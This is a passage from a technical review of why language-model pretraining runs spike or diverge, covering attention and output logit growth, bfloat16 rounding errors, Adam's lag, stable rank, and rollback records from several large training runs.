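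The theory predicts an exponent of α for model size and α/(1 + α) for training steps, so loss should always fall more slowly with extra steps than with extra parameters. Later work found a clearer problem with the second prediction. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for steps. The prediction is also too low for Besiroglu's refit, where a model-size exponent of 0.348 implies 0.258 for data in a single pass, but the fitted value is 0.366.

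Michaud's version of the theory treats model size and data as separate bottlenecks. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adapts the theory to limited data with a joint formula in which both determine the number of quanta learned, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text is available. Repeating the same text doesn't create new rare patterns. The general idea that a long tail of rare patterns lets models keep improving during training seems sound, but the exact exponents and whether the quanta are discrete are much less certain.

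### How the surface changes during pretraining

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, measured the loss surface mainly in models of 93 million and 170 million parameters. Sharpness jumped after the first update and then fell steeply. When they raised the learning rate to its peak within 16 steps, before sharpness had fallen, the loss spiked and then stalled. Over most of the range they tested, a higher peak learning rate required a proportionally longer warmup.

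Later in training, the ratio of learning rate to batch size mattered most. The toy valley gives a reason. A batch 16 times larger has a sixteenth of the noise variance s², so the excess ηs²/4 falls as much as it would if the learning rate were 16 times smaller. Zhou and colleagues tried the larger batch, the smaller learning rate, and a third option that cut the learning rate fourfold and increased the batch size fourfold. All three produced nearly identical loss curves, but cutting the learning rate fourfold alone did not match them.

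After the same number of steps, small batches left the model in a wider basin and large batches left it in a deeper one. The paper's theory is that noise adds a penalty for curvature, so a run with small, noisier batches may settle in a wide basin rather than a slightly deeper but narrower one. A run that started with small batches and increased the batch size late reached nearly the same loss as one that used large batches throughout, with about a quarter of the tokens.

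The early flattening can be reconciled with progressive sharpening, although Zhou and colleagues contrast the two. Kalra and colleagues also saw sharpness fall early in OLMo-2's training, then rise over a long period while the learning rate was falling. Zhou and colleagues took their later measurements at a constant learning rate and along a random direction, which reflects the average curvature and can easily miss a few very steep directions. A surface can widen on average while its steepest directions stay sharp or become sharper.

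### When fine-tuning leaves the pretrained basin

Changing the training data changes the loss surface, and a step that lowers the loss on new data may raise it on the old data. Kalra and colleagues measure this with relative critical sharpness. They calculate it like critical sharpness, except that they compute the update on the new data and check whether it raises the loss on the old data. A learning rate above the resulting limit takes the model out of what they call the pretrained basin, the region where the loss on the old data stays low.

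They applied this to OLMo-2, using updates from various mixtures of mathematics and the web text from its pretraining. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the relative sharpness for web text was about ten times higher than for the other tasks, so even small steps damaged what the model had already learned. When the mixture was almost all web text, tasks such as mathematics limited the step size instead. The limits for different tasks met at about 70% web text, where the model could take the longest steps without harming any of them.

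They then trained the model on a billion tokens with different mixtures and learning rates. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, were usually highest outside the basin, with little web text and a high learning rate, while MMLU scores held up best inside it. The best compromise was about 60% web text with a learning rate of 0.00003, close to the 70% suggested by the sharpness measurements.

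Leaving a basin can help with a specialised task while damaging more general abilities, and the training loss on the new data alone wouldn't reveal the damage. The agreement between 60% and 70% is encouraging, but it comes from one checkpoint and one pair of datasets.

### Tests that change only the data

Developers often blame failed runs on bad data, and some skip batches of text after a loss spike. Zhang, Garg and colleagues tested this explanation in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) by adding random tokens to clean text. They repeated each setting with 20 seeds and counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. On clean text, no run diverged at any model size. In a 540-million-parameter model, no runs diverged with 30% noise and all did with 70%.

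Noise made of random tokens drawn from only five possibilities, almost regardless of which five, caused far more failures than noise drawn from the whole vocabulary of 200,000. This may explain why an earlier study by Jinghan Ru and others, which used noise from the whole vocabulary, found a modest rise in loss but no divergence. The toy language suggests a possible reason for the difference. A uniform choice among five names produces a curvature of 0.2 in each of four directions, while a uniform choice among 200,000 spreads the curvature over so many directions that none exceeds 0.000005. Zhang and colleagues found abnormally large attention logits, the scores that determine how strongly tokens attend to one another, but they didn't measure curvature.

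Larger models, and especially deeper ones, diverged more often at the same noise level. In a model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters, 15% of runs diverged at only 5% noise. Yet QK-layernorm, which normalises the vectors that attention compares, prevented every divergence in the 540-million-parameter model, even at 70% noise. Whether noise destabilises training therefore depends heavily on the architecture. Cleaning the data was still the better remedy, because noise raised the loss on clean text even in runs that did not diverge.

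For the amount and difficulty of data, the controlled evidence comes from much smaller networks. Cohen and colleagues trained networks on subsets of different sizes from the same image collection and found that sharpness rose further on larger subsets. Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, offer an explanation based on a network with one neuron per layer and no nonlinear steps. They define a dataset's difficulty Q as, in effect, the squared length of the shortest set of weights with which a linear model could fit every example exactly. In a two-layer network with balanced layers, the sharpness at the minimum is at least

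(σ²√Q + d²/√Q) / N

where N is the number of examples, σ is the largest singular value of the input data, and d measures how far the labels line up with that direction. For difficult datasets the first part dominates, so if σ²/N stays the same, four times the difficulty roughly doubles this lower bound. Q increased with the number of examples in two image collections and one of spoken commands.

This partly explains why sharpness rises. Harder data requires larger weights, which make the loss surface more curved. Harder data can therefore bring a run to the edge of stability at a learning rate that would be low enough to avoid it on easier data. However, a run can reach the edge without diverging, and these experiments used squared error on small datasets, which a network can fit exactly.

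No one has yet tested the effect of diversity as cleanly, because adding languages or subjects to a training set usually also changes its difficulty, its noise and the frequency of its patterns. Kalra's mixtures come closest, but they measure how much one kind of data interferes with another in a finished model, not whether a more varied corpus makes pretraining more likely to fail.

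## What makes a training run spike or diverge

The loss is often one of the last things to go wrong in a failing run. Another quantity in the model or optimiser may have been growing or shrinking for thousands of steps before the loss rises. Researchers have traced failures to attention scores, output logits, Adam's running averages and the shape of the weight matrices. In some of these cases, rounding errors alone determine whether a run succeeds.

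### Attention scores that grow too large

For each token, an attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. The score, or attention logit, between two tokens is

score = (query · key) / √d

where d is the length of the lists. Softmax then turns one token's scores into weights that add up to 1. If one score is 20 above all the others, its token gets practically all the weight. The layer then learns very little about where else to look, because the slope of softmax is almost zero when one weight is close to 1. Its output can also change abruptly. A 1% fall in a score of 4,000 is 40, enough to hand nearly all the weight to a token whose score was 20 lower.

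In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that attention scores grow because queries and keys get longer, not because they point in more similar directions. Each score is the product of a query and a key, so doubling the length of both quadruples the score. They suggest that this is why the growth becomes uncontrolled.

The usual remedy is QK-layernorm, which Mostafa Dehghani and others proposed in 2023 after encountering the problem in a 22-billion-parameter image model. It rescales every query and key to a length of √d before the layer compares them. No score can then exceed √d, which is about 11 for d = 128, unless the model learns to scale the vectors up again. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the failure in small models at high learning rates, and QK-layernorm prevented it there too.

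The largest attention logit can give early warning of divergence, but the threshold depends on the cause. Zhang and colleagues measured it at step 1,000 in two groups of 540-million-parameter models. One group was trained on clean data at high learning rates, and the other on text mixed with random tokens at a lower learning rate. In the first group, runs diverged only in settings where the largest logit passed about 4,000. With noisy data the threshold was about 1,800, and the logit stayed below 4,000 even when every run diverged. Both thresholds also held in larger models. So if a run diverges with a largest logit of 2,500, cleaning the data is likely to help more than lowering the learning rate.

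A setting that passes a threshold is risky, but some of the 20 seeds in such a setting still trained normally. The thresholds also depend on the training schedule and on when the measurement is taken. Wortsman and colleagues put the threshold for high learning rates at 10,000, measured at step 2,000 of a longer run.

### Output logits that drift together

The output layer holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the product of its vector with h, the final list of numbers that the network has computed from the text so far. The gradient of the loss for token i's vector is

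(p_i − y_i) × h

Here p_i is the probability that the model gave to token i, and y_i is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. The p values and the y values each add up to 1, so the gradients add up to zero over the vocabulary. Plain gradient descent therefore moves some vectors along h and others against it, but leaves the average vector unchanged.

Adam breaks this balance because it divides each gradient by its own typical size, and rare tokens usually have small gradients. With a vocabulary of three tokens, one of them rare, the factors that multiply h might look like this:

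| Token | Probability | Gradient factor | Typical size | After Adam's division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, common | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| B, common and correct | 0.2 | −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |
| C, rare | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | | 0.9 |

The sum is no longer zero, so the average vector moves a little at every step. Felix and Tobias Stollenwerk traced this drift to Adam in 2025. Wrong tokens always have positive factors, which push their logits down, and Adam magnifies the push for rare tokens. Wortsman and colleagues saw output logits become very negative towards the end of training, which fits this explanation.

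In exact arithmetic, the drift would do no harm. Adding the same number c to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^c, which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same. The gradient passed back to the rest of the network doesn't change either. It is the sum of each output vector times (p_i − y_i), so shifting every vector by the same amount adds that amount times the sum of (p_i − y_i), which is zero.

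Yet developers have found that controlling the drift makes training more stable. The most common method is z-loss, which Google's researchers introduced in 2022 while training PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. It adds a penalty of

0.0001 × (ln Z)²

to the loss, where Z is the sum of e^logit over the vocabulary. A common shift of c leaves the ordinary loss alone but changes ln Z by exactly c. If ln Z starts at zero, a shift of 300 adds a penalty of 9, several times the normal loss of a language model.

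The z-loss penalty barely changes when a single logit heads towards minus infinity, because that logit contributes almost nothing to Z. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) propose a more direct remedy, which subtracts the average output vector from every output vector after each step. They also tried a gentler version that penalizes the squared length of the average vector.

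The comparison of these methods used models of 16 million to 221 million parameters and seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Each method's score was the average gap between the final loss at each learning rate and the loss at the best one, so a lower score means that the method tolerates a wider range of learning rates. For the largest model, the score was 0.412 with no remedy, 0.253 with weight decay, 0.109 with z-loss, 0.073 with a cap on the size of each logit (which Google used in its Gemma 2 models), 0.061 with centring and 0.056 with the penalty on the average vector. Some runs with z-loss diverged at the highest learning rates. The differences between the better methods are too small to rank them, because chance affects whether a run diverges.

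### Why a harmless shift does harm in bfloat16

Most large models train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds numbers to eight significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers widens as they get larger. Between 2^e and 2^(e+1), the gap is 2^(e−7). It is about 0.008 for numbers between 1 and 2, but 2 for numbers between 256 and 512, and 8 for numbers between 1,024 and 2,048.

If a model chooses between two tokens with logits 0 and 1, their probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73. Adding 300 to both logits leaves the exact probabilities unchanged, but bfloat16 can't represent 301, and the usual rounding rule turns it into 300. The logits are then equal, so each token gets a probability of 0.5. If 301 were added instead, the logits would round to 300 and 302, doubling the difference and giving probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88. Software normally subtracts the largest logit before applying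 softmax to avoid enormous exponentials, but this can't restore a difference already lost to rounding.

So the drift matters when the average logit is large compared with the spread between logits. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether this rounding, or quantisation, causes runs to fail in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*. They trained models of 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters on web text, using AdamW and deliberately high learning rates. Every model had QK-layernorm, which ruled out growing attention logits as the main cause.

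### Failures that arrive late

The longest runs used 404-million-parameter models and 96 billion tokens, or about 240 tokens per parameter. Two of these runs, with different learning rates, had almost the same loss for most of training. Then the loss in the higher-rate run began to climb and never recovered, while its output logits grew faster and faster. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues call this a time-bomb spike, although it is a divergence in this report's terms. In a separate comparison of 28-million-parameter runs lasting 4, 8, 12 and 16 billion tokens, the shorter runs ended before the problem appeared. A short trial can therefore miss a failure that appears only after a full run has used most of its compute.

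The most informative experiment varied the precision of the output layer and left the rest of the network alone. It used 28-million-parameter models trained on 16 billion tokens, with three settings:

- FP32 does everything in the output layer with 32-bit numbers.
- Mixed bfloat16, the standard choice for large models, stores the weights in 32 bits but converts them to 16 bits for the calculation.
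- Full bfloat16 also stores the output layer's weights and optimiser averages in 16 bits.

The table gives the number of runs, out of five seeds, that developed a late divergence. A dash means that no result is reported.

| Output layer | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Mixed bfloat16 | – | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Full bfloat16 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

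The logits also grew in the FP32 runs, but the loss stayed stable. This is strong evidence that logit growth alone doesn't make training fail, but that it does when combined with low precision. Comparing FP32 with mixed bfloat16 is a cleaner test than comparing it with runs that store the weights in 16 bits, because 16-bit storage can also round away small updates.

The researchers tracked the error during training by recalculating the logits in 32 bits from the same h and comparing them with the 16-bit logits. The error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. Z-loss and centring both kept it low and prevented the late divergences in all five seeds.

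So did a third remedy, which trains the output layer with plain gradient descent and momentum while AdamW handles everything else. Plain gradient descent doesn't rescale individual gradients, so the average output vector doesn't move. It needs momentum of 0.99 instead of the usual 0.9 to make up for losing the larger steps that Adam gives to rare tokens. In the 404-million-parameter runs, it remained stable at a learning rate of 0.3, where every version of AdamW failed, even with z-loss or centring. But with full bfloat16, it ended at a noticeably higher loss than the other two remedies.

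One control used a version of softmax and its loss, published by Jonathan Barron and others, that corrects a different rounding error, in the gradients of very confident predictions. This version doesn't stop the drift or recover lost differences between logits. With full bfloat16, all five seeds still diverged, but later. With mixed bfloat16, none of the five diverged within 16 billion tokens, even though the logits and their rounding error kept growing. Inaccurate logits alone therefore weren't enough to cause divergence in that time, and rounding in the gradients probably contributes.

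### Masking tokens and skipping batches

The PaLM team dealt with roughly 20 spikes by returning to a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipping the batches around the spike, according to *COPUS* (2026). When the team trained the model on the same batches from a different checkpoint, the spikes didn't come back, so the batches were not enough to cause a spike by themselves. Newer systems often leave narrow spikes alone and roll back only when the loss stays high.

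Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues tested the practice on fast spikes, which recover by themselves. A few tokens caused most of the visible jump in loss. In a 162-million-parameter model, leaving out the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses removed the major spikes but also slowed the overall fall in loss.

The worst token examined came at the end of "Commandery", an uncommon but ordinary word. The model gave an unrelated ending a logit of 782, and the loss on that token was 610. Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7. The model was in a state where a slight change of context could produce an absurd prediction, even though the text wasn't corrupt.

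They also skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above the recent average, and restored the optimiser to its state one or two steps before. New spikes soon followed, so skipping one batch isn't enough to stabilise an unstable model. The test is weaker evidence about longer rollbacks. PaLM's may have worked better because they went back 100 steps and continued on different text, which could change the course of training more than going back a step or two.

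Adding learnable scales to these models' normalisation layers, a small change to the architecture, worked better. It largely eliminated the fast spikes in five pairs of otherwise identical runs. The late divergences came from models that already had learnable scales, so the two kinds of failure need separate treatment.

### The same kind of rounding error inside attention

Attention layers also use softmax, so the gradients with respect to one token's attention scores add up to zero. The gradient for its query therefore depends only on how the keys differ from one another, so adding the same vector to every key should change nothing.

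Rounding also breaks this rule. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four keys that all have 65,536 as their first entry. The gradients of the four scores are 1 + η, −1, −η and 0, where η is 3/1,024. These add up to zero, so the first entry of the query's gradient should also be zero. But bfloat16 rounds 1 + η to 1, which changes the sum to −η. Multiplying this error by 65,536 and the attention layer's scaling factor of 1/8 gives −24.

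The problem appeared while training a 450-million-parameter model with FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for computing attention quickly. The run looked healthy for 25 billion tokens. Then the gradients grew a thousandfold, and after 50 billion tokens the loss was 0.2 higher than in an identical run with 32-bit attention. No number overflowed, so the software gave no error.

Only two of the model's 24 layers had gone wrong. The researchers froze the model after 33.6 billion tokens of training and recalculated the gradients of those two layers in 32-bit precision, keeping the model's outputs bit-for-bit identical. The whole model's gradient shrank more than a hundredfold, so nearly all of it had been rounding error.

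Engineers already knew that the part of the program that computes attention's outputs was one source of error. Fixing it stopped the blow-up, but the query gradients in the affected layers were still typically wrong by about twice their own size. A typical attention score in one of those layers reached about 49,000, compared with 7 in the run with 32-bit attention. The final loss was only 0.01 to 0.02 higher, a difference a developer could easily miss.

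The full remedy restores the zero sum after rounding. It matched the loss of 32-bit attention while taking 4.7% more time per step, compared with 33% more for the best 32-bit version. In these runs, rounding error drove up the attention logits, and larger keys then magnified the error. Developers usually attribute growing logits to the learning rate or the architecture, so these results add another possible cause, though they come from one model size and one type of chip.

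Qiu and Yao's earlier paper, *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025), also attributed training failures to rounding in fast attention. They found that the rounding errors are biased in one direction and combine with similar patterns at many steps, so they build up in the weights instead of cancelling. Their modification stabilised their own training, but when Chen, Dong and colleagues tried the released code, the run stalled early.

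### A running average that reacts too late

Adam can also cause spikes without any help from rounding. Its steps are proportional to η/√v, where v is the running average of the squared gradient g²:

new v = β2 × old v + (1 − β2) × g²

When training goes well, gradients shrink and so does v, the running average of their squares, so the steps get longer relative to the gradient. Eventually they can pass the stability limit, and the gradients start to grow. Each update changes v by (1 − β2)(g² − v), so v keeps falling until g² exceeds it. If g is a hundredth of √v when the gradients start to grow, it has to grow about a hundredfold before v rises and shortens the steps again.

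Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, showed this on the parabola ½x². With momentum of 0.9, Adam's stability limit is η/√v = 38. Whatever the learning rate, the loss spiked when the ratio reached about 38. In one run with β2 = 0.99, training became unstable at step 782, but v kept falling until step 845. With less momentum and β2 = 0.5, v followed the gradient closely and the run only oscillated gently.

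Spikes like these can therefore occur even on a simple loss surface. Lowering the learning rate over time doesn't always help. Bai and colleagues proved that, in a simple one-parameter case, common schedules can't keep Adam stable if β2 is close enough to 1.

They propose lowering β2. Even if the gradients vanish, √v takes nearly 1,400 steps to halve when β2 is 0.999, compared with about 27 when it is 0.95. At the higher setting, √v can therefore stay far above the gradients for a long time. When they trained a 187-million-parameter language model on 100 billion tokens, spikes were less frequent at lower values of β2. Many recent large models already use 0.95 or less. In a small network, raising the constant that Adam adds to √v also stopped a spike, because it limits how small the divisor can get.

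One proposed warning sign is the curvature along the current gradient, adjusted for Adam's rescaling. In a small network trained with Adam, the highest curvature in any direction passed the limit at 10 steps, but only seven spikes occurred, each when the curvature along the gradient also passed the limit. In a language model with 10 million parameters, noise made single readings unreliable, so the test required three consecutive readings above the limit. This matched all seven of that model's spikes. However, the third reading comes from the following step, so the test partly confirms a spike instead of predicting it.

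They also saw gradients shrink in certain layers before a spike, but in the *K2-Horizon* runs the gradient norm was of little use as a warning. These findings are compatible, because a drop in one layer may not show up in a norm taken over the whole model. Measuring curvature would be more direct, but their method needs a lot of compute above about 200 million parameters. Critical sharpness takes much less compute to measure and might be a practical substitute.

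The same lag may explain some spikes that developers cause by changing settings during training. *COPUS*, a system that changes the batch size during training, raises the learning rate when it enlarges the batch. Short spikes often followed, but they all subsided within a few steps. The paper attributes them to Adam's average still reflecting conditions from before the change.

### Weight matrices that stretch too far in one direction

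A weight matrix stretches some inputs more than others, and its singular values measure how much. The stable rank describes how evenly the stretching is spread:

stable rank = (sum of squared singular values) / (largest squared singular value)

A matrix with four singular values of 1 has a stable rank of 4. If nearly all the stretching moves into one direction while the sum of the squared singular values stays at 4, the stable rank falls towards 1 and the largest singular value rises towards 2.

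A gradient passes back through every layer, so these stretches multiply. Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *MSign*, prove a lower bound on the largest total stretch. If every layer can stretch something by at least M, and neighbouring layers' strongest directions line up by at least a (where 1 is perfect alignment), the total is at least

(aM)^L / a

for L layers. With 24 layers and perfect alignment, M = 1.1 gives about 10, and M = 1.5 gives about 17,000. In their smallest model, the stable rank dropped sharply around step 20,000 and the alignment between layers rose. The run collapsed about 10,000 steps later.

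They saw failures in four models trained with AdamW:

| Model | Layers | Collapse near step | Tokens seen by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million parameters | 24 | 30,000 | 3.7 billion |
| 40 million | 28 | 50,000 | 3.3 billion |
| 1 billion | 16 | 2,000 | 0.13 billion |
| 3 billion, 1 billion active per token | 16 | 3,000 | 0.2 billion |

MSign, an addition to the optimiser, periodically sets all the non-zero singular values of a matrix to the same size, then rescales the matrix to its original overall size. Applied every 100 steps, it prevented all four failures and slowed training of the three larger models by 5% to 7%. In the two smaller models, applying it every 10,000 steps still prevented collapse, but applying it every 100,000 steps did not.

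MSign worked when applied only to attention layers and failed when applied only to the small networks between them. Preventing large attention scores probably doesn't fully explain this, because Ren and colleagues single out the matrices that process attention's output, which don't enter the score formula.

Restoring stable rank stopped the failures, which is good evidence that it matters. How often a drop in stable rank causes failures in other runs is less clear. The 1-billion-parameter run used batches of only 66,000 tokens and a learning rate of 0.001, and it collapsed almost immediately, so it doesn't resemble a well-tuned large run. Ren and colleagues describe their mechanism as sufficient but not necessary for failure. Their explanation of why stable rank falls also relies on assumptions that may not hold in real networks.

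### How much the arithmetic explains

In the precision experiment, the number format of a single layer determined whether a run diverged. The text, the objective and the rest of the network were the same, so the task itself can be learned stably. The remedies support this, because none of them makes text easier to predict. Z-loss changes the loss, centring changes the output vectors, and momentum without Adam changes the optimiser, but all three keep the logits in a range where bfloat16 can represent the differences between them.

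Most of the fixes add little overhead, and some are already in use. The open-source Marin project includes z-loss in its latest recipe, and its smaller tests did substantially worse without it. Kimi K3, a large Chinese open model, keeps attention outputs in 32 bits during training.

The evidence doesn't justify blaming every failure on rounding, though. Any method that keeps logits small also reduces rounding error, so some of the successful remedies may work for another reason. In a harsher test, with a learning rate of 0.25 and no learnable scales in the normalisation layers, 404-million-parameter models with z-loss or centring still ended with losses above 6. The direct evidence from 32-bit output layers comes from 28-million-parameter models trained without weight decay, although weight decay tends to delay these failures. Their learning rate of 0.1 was also more than 600 times the peak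 rate of the 32-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model. Small models tolerate higher rates, but Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not fully carry over to large models in normal conditions.

Adam's lag and the loss of stable rank can both destabilize training even without rounding error. Data can also trigger divergence, as it did in the runs with noisy text. QK-layernorm prevented those divergences, so whether the noisy text made training diverge depended on the architecture.

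The cause of a spike in the largest runs is often unknown. In a November 2026 review, Farid lists as an open problem whether these spikes are catapults, crossings of the stability limit or escapes from a basin. The answer affects what a developer should do, because a catapult may be harmless but an escape from a basin may not be. Bai and colleagues found both harmless and harmful spikes in their own language models, but they have no reliable way to tell the two kinds apart.

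## Whether instability grows with model size

Larger models become unstable at learning rates where smaller ones train stably. There is much less evidence that larger models are more unstable when developers choose settings to suit each size, and there is some evidence that they are easier to tune.

The belief that instability comes with size dates from the first very large training runs. PaLM, at 540 billion parameters, had about 20 loss spikes. *COPUS* reports that the developers of OPT, a family of open language models that Meta released in 2022, had similar trouble and lowered the learning rate before restarting. Wortsman and colleagues describe teams seeing failures in large models that hadn't appeared in smaller ones with the same hyperparameters. That comparison can't show whether size itself caused the failures or the hyperparameters were poorly chosen for that size, and few groups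 could afford to have a huge run fail repeatedly to find out.

### Small models fail in the same ways

Wortsman and colleagues looked for the same failures in small models by raising the learning rate. Their models ranged from a few million to 1.2 billion parameters, with a few at 4.8 billion. They tried seven peak learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3, and each standard run lasted 100,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens.

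Both failures appeared in small models. Attention logits grew out of control, and output logits drifted even in a model with 2.4 million parameters. The remedies used in large runs worked too. Without QK-layernorm, larger models diverged at lower learning rates. With it, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3, 2,000 times the peak rate of the 32-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model.

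To compare sizes, they measured learning rate sensitivity, the average gap from the best loss across learning rates, and capped the loss of a diverged run at that of an untrained model. Stollenwerk and colleagues later used the same measure to compare remedies. QK-layernorm lowered sensitivity considerably, but sensitivity still rose with model size, and it rose faster when the extra parameters went into more layers than when they went into wider ones. A longer warmup also reduced sensitivity, especially in the larger models.

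Wortsman and colleagues also used their experiments to predict whether a larger model would diverge. For models without QK-layernorm, they plotted the largest attention logit early in training against model size and fitted a curve for each learning rate. All the runs with logits above 10,000 had diverged. From the curve for a learning rate of 0.01, they predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed 10,000. They trained one, and it diverged, with a largest logit close to the predicted value.

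This was only one prediction, and the threshold came from runs that had already failed. The researchers then tested whether they could have found the threshold using only a small model, by forcing the attention logits of a 10-million-parameter network to chosen sizes. Its loss got worse when the logits reached around 1,000. By 10,000, it predicted text less well than a model that uses only the previous token.

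They found another problem that does appear as models grow, at least when one of Adam's settings stays fixed. Adam adds a tiny constant, usually 10^−8, to the number it divides each gradient by. Gradients shrink as models grow, and in a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3 they became about as small as the constant, so the updates were too small. Lowering the constant to 10^−15 improved the loss, while raising it to 10^−6 made the run diverge. Raising the same constant had stopped a spike in the small network that Bai and colleagues studied, so whether raising it helps depends on the model.

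These experiments show that the failures don't require a large model. But they covered slow divergence, not the sudden spikes that PaLM had. The best evidence on spikes comes from the logs of full-scale runs.

### Six models and one spike detector

*K2-Horizon*, published in November 2026, applies the same definition of a spike to models of six sizes. At each step, the loss gets a score:

z = (loss − recent median) / (1.4826 × typical deviation)

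The recent median is the median loss over the preceding 1% of the run, and the typical deviation is the median distance of those losses from it. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve, multiplying this distance by 1.4826 gives their standard deviation. A spike begins when z exceeds 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps. The test is sensitive to small jumps. In one example, the largest model's loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, which gave a z of about 15, so a jump a third as large would have reached the threshold.

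After a bad spike, the team could return to an earlier checkpoint and abandon the steps since then. They counted this as a rollback if it went back more than 250 steps, the usual distance between checkpoints. In the table, "kept" spikes occurred in steps that led to the final model, and "discarded" spikes occurred in steps the team abandoned. Two of the models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, so each token uses only some of the parameters.

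| Model | Peak learning rate | Spikes kept | Spikes discarded | Share discarded | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 0.0008 | 65 | 2 | 3% | 0.5 |
| 3.7 billion | 0.0004 | 225 | 1 | 0.4% | 0.1 |
| 7 billion | 0.0003 | 403 | 106 | 21% | 3.9 |
| 32 billion | 0.00015 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 1.2 |
| 36 billion, about 5 billion active | 0.0004 | 30 | 3 | 9% | 0.5 |
| 375 billion, about 23 billion active, phase 1 | 0.00014 | 83 | 184 | 69% | 13.8 |
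| The same model, phase 2 | 0.00014 | 71 | 38 | 35% | 4.6 |

The largest model had the most rollbacks per step, but the other models' rates don't follow the order of their sizes. The most informative comparison is between the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, which trained on exactly the same batches in the same order, so the text alone can't explain differences in their stability. The smaller model was less stable, with four times as many spikes on its final path and more than three times as many rollbacks. One of those rollbacks went back 22,124 steps, or about 440 billion tokens of training.

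A higher learning rate may be part of the reason, since the 7-billion model's was twice the 32-billion model's. But the 3.7-billion model's rate was even higher, and it needed only one rollback in 1.1 million steps. The 3.7-billion model saw the data in a different order, so a particular combination of model state, batches and learning rate may have caused trouble for the 7-billion model. The difference could also be due to chance, since the record covers one run of each model and nobody knows how much the counts would change with a different seed.

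### What else differed between the runs

The 375-billion-parameter model is a poor test of whether size causes instability because it also differed from the smaller models in other ways. It used another data mixture and batches of 34 million tokens instead of 20 million. It also lacked a change to the normalisation layers that the K2 Team credits with making training substantially more stable. Ordinary normalisation rescales a token's list of numbers as a whole, so a single entry can grow as large as the square root of the list's length. The change rescales the list in separate groups, which lowers that limit. The limit was between 32 and 36 in the four models with this change, compared with 78 in the largest model.

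The comparison also depends on whether rollbacks are counted per step or per token, because the 375-billion model processed more text in each step than the 7-billion model. Per trillion tokens, the 375-billion model had 4.1 rollbacks in phase 1 and 1.4 in phase 2, compared with 2.0 for the 7-billion model. By this measure, the larger model was more stable than the smaller one during the second half of its pretraining.

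The number of rollbacks per step fell by two-thirds between the two phases, even though the architecture and the peak learning rate stayed the same. This is evidence against a simple effect of size. At the boundary, the team changed the data mixture, discarded Adam's running averages and warmed the learning rate up again. Any of these changes might have helped, and so might the fact that the model had already trained on 7 trillion tokens.

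The learning rate schedule seems to affect when spikes happen. Only the 0.9-billion model had a learning rate that fell gradually during pretraining, and 91% of its spikes came in the first 40% of the run, compared with 43% to 67% for the runs with a constant rate. The K2 Team suspects that a constant high rate allows spikes to continue late into training. When the largest model's rate came down in the next stage of training, it still had 12 spikes in 57,000 steps, but only two had a z of 10 or more. A typical spike in phase 1 peaked at a z of about 17.

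The number of rollbacks also depends on engineers' judgment. A monitor returned the largest model to a recent checkpoint when the loss stayed high for ten steps, and engineers decided whether to go back further. Five of this model's 40 rollbacks didn't follow a spike. A more cautious team could have rolled back more often during an equally stable run.

### The spike near step 199,538

Late in phase 1, the largest model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The team resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and the loss spiked again at nearly the same step. They resumed ten times in all. Six attempts reached step 199,538, and in five of them a spike began there or within the next four steps.

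Training finally passed step 199,538 without a spike after a rollback to step 196,000, which required repeating about 117 billion tokens of training. Four later attempts that resumed from step 199,500 also passed without a spike, presumably using the checkpoint saved after that rollback.

More spikes soon followed, near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The team resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times and got past this stretch only after going back to step 200,000.

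If each attempt used the same batches, as the word "replay" in the team's account suggests, the text alone can't have caused the spike near step 199,538. The model and its optimiser must also have been in a vulnerable state by step 199,500, and going back thousands of steps let them reach that point in a different state. This explanation fits the PaLM team's finding that the batches around a spike did no harm when training started from another checkpoint. It would also explain why short restarts can fail repeatedly, since they restore the same vulnerable state each time.

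This episode makes the 69% share of discarded spikes harder to interpret. The K2 Team counts a spike again each time it recurs on a new attempt, so a few bad stretches with dozens of restarts could account for many of the 184. The final model avoided those updates, but phase 1 did not necessarily contain 184 independent failures.

### Records from other large runs

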